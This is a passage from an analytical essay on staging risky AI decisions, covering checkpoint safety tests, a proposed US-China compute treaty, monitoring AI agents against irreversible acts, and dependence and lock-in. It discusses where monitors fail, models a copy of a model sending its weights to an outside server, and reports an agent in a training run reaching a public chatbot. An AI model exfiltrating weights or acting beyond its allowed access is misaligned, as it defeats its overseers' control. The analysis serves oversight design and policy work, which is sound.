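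A developer can also stop training partway, because it saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Anthropic's first scaling policy called for safety tests whenever effective computing had grown fourfold. In a run sixteen times as large as the last one, that would mean testing after a quarter of the computing and again at the end, with no tests during the other three-quarters, which produces the most capable versions. Tests at equal intervals of computing would be better placed, though they would interrupt the work more often.

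A developer can reverse a training run by deleting the model and writing off the money spent on computing, so the run is a grade 2 decision on the scale used earlier. This assumes that the model did nothing outside the company and that nobody stole it. The first assumption can fail, as it did in September when an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot. Withholding internet access and real tools until a saved copy of the model has passed its tests keeps the run closer to a two-way decision.

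This decision gives an adviser the most practice. The adviser can forecast dozens of test scores for each saved copy of the model, and the developer will know most of the results within weeks. The developer can stop at any point, but stopping saves little money on chips because they cost nearly as much idle as busy.

### An international limit on AI development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead it. The parties would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

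An appendix sketches how the world could get there in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential disclosures every year and give notice of large training runs.
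3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, using those solutions.

The first three stages are real smaller versions of the full decision, and either side can abandon them with little loss. But the sequence does not specify what evidence should lead the parties to move to the next stage or go back.

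A test of the inspections would fit naturally in stage three. Each government could hide forbidden training runs among its declared work, and the other's inspectors could look for them. An AI adviser that recommended the treaty could forecast how many the inspectors would find. If they found 20 out of 20, the two governments could be 95% confident of a detection rate above 86%.

But an inspection exercise doesn't reproduce the incentives of a real violation. A government that hides a practice run loses nothing if inspectors find it and gains nothing if they don't, and a real violator would use whatever method the exercise had failed to cover. A trial between two countries also reveals little about how other countries would behave. Scher and colleagues think a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere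 caught up.

Delay also makes this sequence harder to complete. Inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than the use of an existing model for AI research. Scher and colleagues were relatively unconcerned about this because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance research much on their own. That judgement is already dated, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes. If the early stages take years while companies keep training, the last stage may no longer be verifiable. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to a temporary freeze at the current frontier before the confidence-building is complete, although companies might then save their largest training runs until it ended.

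The treaty is designed to be hard to leave. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The drafters want to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons. Making exit this hard conflicts with staging, which works best when people can easily go back. A limit that is easier to leave is easier to correct if it proves mistaken, but it gives the other side less assurance.

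Correcting the treaty from within would also be difficult. A review conference would meet every three years, but amendments would need consensus in an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a loosening that the other wanted, and might well do so if it believed that the limit hurt the other side more.

### When nobody can step in

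A stage is useful only if people can act on what they see. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve system economists writing in their own names, model AI agents that people monitor while they work, such as trading programs. In their model, most violations build up gradually, and a fast enough monitor can stop them, but it can't stop an irreversible act that happens all at once.

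Suppose such an act occurs at a constant average rate Λ for as long as the agent is able to do it. The chance that it happens at least once in a period of length T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

The formula has no term for monitoring, because monitors learn of the act only when it is complete. Adding monitors, checking faster or giving monitors greater powers to intervene therefore leaves the chance unchanged. Only lowering Λ or shortening T reduces it, and removing the ability to carry out the act makes Λ zero.

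For example, suppose each copy of a model has a one-in-100,000 chance per week of sending the company's weights to an outside server. With 1,000 copies running for a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 41%, however closely people watch. With ten copies running for six weeks, it is 0.06%. A small stage therefore limits exposure to a rare harm but provides almost no evidence about how dangerous the full version would be.

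The result follows almost directly from two assumptions, and Nagaraj and Lee say that it depends on them. The act must take no time, and nothing the monitors do may change the rate at which it occurs. If either assumption fails, monitoring can help.

Monitors can stop an act before it is completed if the act must take longer than they need to notice and react. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor that checks a trading agent ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to recognise a violation. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds needs about 17 minutes. A ten-minute hold on each irreversible transfer would therefore give the first monitor enough time, but not the second.

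Companies can deliberately add a delay before an action takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee list settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments, and classify them as prevention because they change what the agent can do. In OpenAI's September incident, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run, so a one-hour hold on outgoing files would have been too short, but a one-day hold would have been long enough.

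Warning signs also weaken the assumption. If an agent usually breaks smaller rules before doing something irreversible, switching it off after a smaller breach leaves it less time to act. The model rules this out by assuming that monitors cannot affect the rate. It also leaves out deterrence, which works on people because they may hold back if they expect an investigation afterwards. It is uncertain whether deterrence works on AI agents.

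So the developer should sort its model's possible acts before week 0 and, at every stage, withhold the ability to do anything sudden, final and without warning. That includes publishing files, deleting backups and moving money, at least until a person has to approve these acts or a delay leaves time to stop them.

### Reversible steps that add up

Some decisions become irreversible even though no single step is. The National Research Council gave this as the main reason for holding Decision Points. It feared that a series of small decisions, each "made on narrow criteria", would lead a programme onto an unsound path.

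In the running example, a sound model is worth 100 and a faulty one loses 200, so the leadership should stop using the model when the chance that it is sound drops below two-thirds. Suppose that going back loses c, because staff have reorganised their work around the model. The leadership should then stop only if the chance is below (200 − c) / 300. If every stage adds 20 to c, this threshold falls by about 7 percentage points per stage, until no result at the gate would justify stopping.

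| Stages completed | Cost of going back | Stop only if the chance that the model is sound is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 20 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 47% |
| 5 | 100 | 33% |
| 10 | 200 | Never |

By the tenth stage, the leadership could be certain that the model was faulty and still gain nothing by stopping, even though each stage made only a small difference and nobody acted irrationally.

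Dependence of this kind is a real cost, but sunk costs, which the company cannot recover whatever it decides, should not enter the calculation. People often count them anyway. Leaders who treat 50 of past spending as a loss they can still avoid will act after the first stage as if going back cost 70, and will not go back until the chance drops below 43%.

Lost skills make a decision to adopt AI harder to reverse, and the loss is hard to see because nobody uses those skills while the AI works. A 2025 study led by the Polish doctor Krzysztof Budzyń looked at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI help in four clinics. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of these examinations before the clinics adopted AI, and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. If doctors did lose skill, a clinic that withdraws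 its AI would be worse off for a time than if it had never used it.

The two-week withdrawal in the developer's plan measures this directly. If a team produced 100 experiments a month before it got the model, 120 with it and 85 during the withdrawal, it has become dependent on the model, at least temporarily. Leadership could decide in advance to stop widening access when the estimated loss from going back reaches 50, which would keep the stopping threshold at 50%. Teams could also keep doing part of the work without the model.

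On a larger scale, writers call the result lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its goals almost indefinitely, because software that can be copied exactly could replace people, who retire and change their minds. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that choices made around the arrival of advanced AI could shape the very long run. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need people's labour, and as AI replaces that labour, people could lose influence without any single decision to remove it.

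The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, doubts that such long-range claims are usually right. He argues that the effects of most actions shrink over time and that historians have found few clear cases of lasting influence. His objection is strong against predictions about thousands of years, which cannot be tested. It matters less for staging, because a dependence that lasts ten years is enough to make a gate useless. *Gradual Disempowerment* also does not show that the process would go unnoticed. AI advisers that served their users well might be the first to warn them, although companies that sell these advisers profit from the dependence.

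A reader commenting on a Forethought essay proposes concentrating on the decisions most likely to entrench somebody's power, such as launching self-replicating space probes, and creating mechanisms to block them. This resembles Nagaraj and Lee's remedy of removing the ability to act. It would not stop dependence that grows slowly, because there is no single act to block. For that, people need regular reviews of the whole path since the beginning, as the National Research Council recommended, and some way to measure how hard it would now be to go back.

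### Four decisions against the four tests

| Decision | Does a smaller version exist? | Does it carry the same danger? | Can people undo it? | Will someone be able and willing to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes: access on the company's servers, then deliberate attacks on an internal copy | Partly; outsiders can remove safeguards and may find new methods later | Not once an outsider has a copy | The company can until publication; afterwards nobody can |
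| Letting a new model do AI research | Yes: test tasks, one team, then small successors | Largely for common faults; poorly for faults that need many copies or pass to a successor | Within days at first; at growing cost as work comes to depend on it | Yes, if permissions lapse by default and outsiders hold the triggers |
| Starting a larger training run | Yes: small runs and saved copies | Yes for overall skill; less so for particular abilities | Yes, by writing off the computing, unless the model has acted outside or leaked | The developer can, under pressure from rivals and idle chips |
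| Signing an international limit | Partly: notices, disclosures and trial inspections | No; trials give nobody a reason to cheat and leave out most countries | Cheaply before the limit starts; over years once a country has given up its chips | Either leading power can leave, but each can block a change to the terms |
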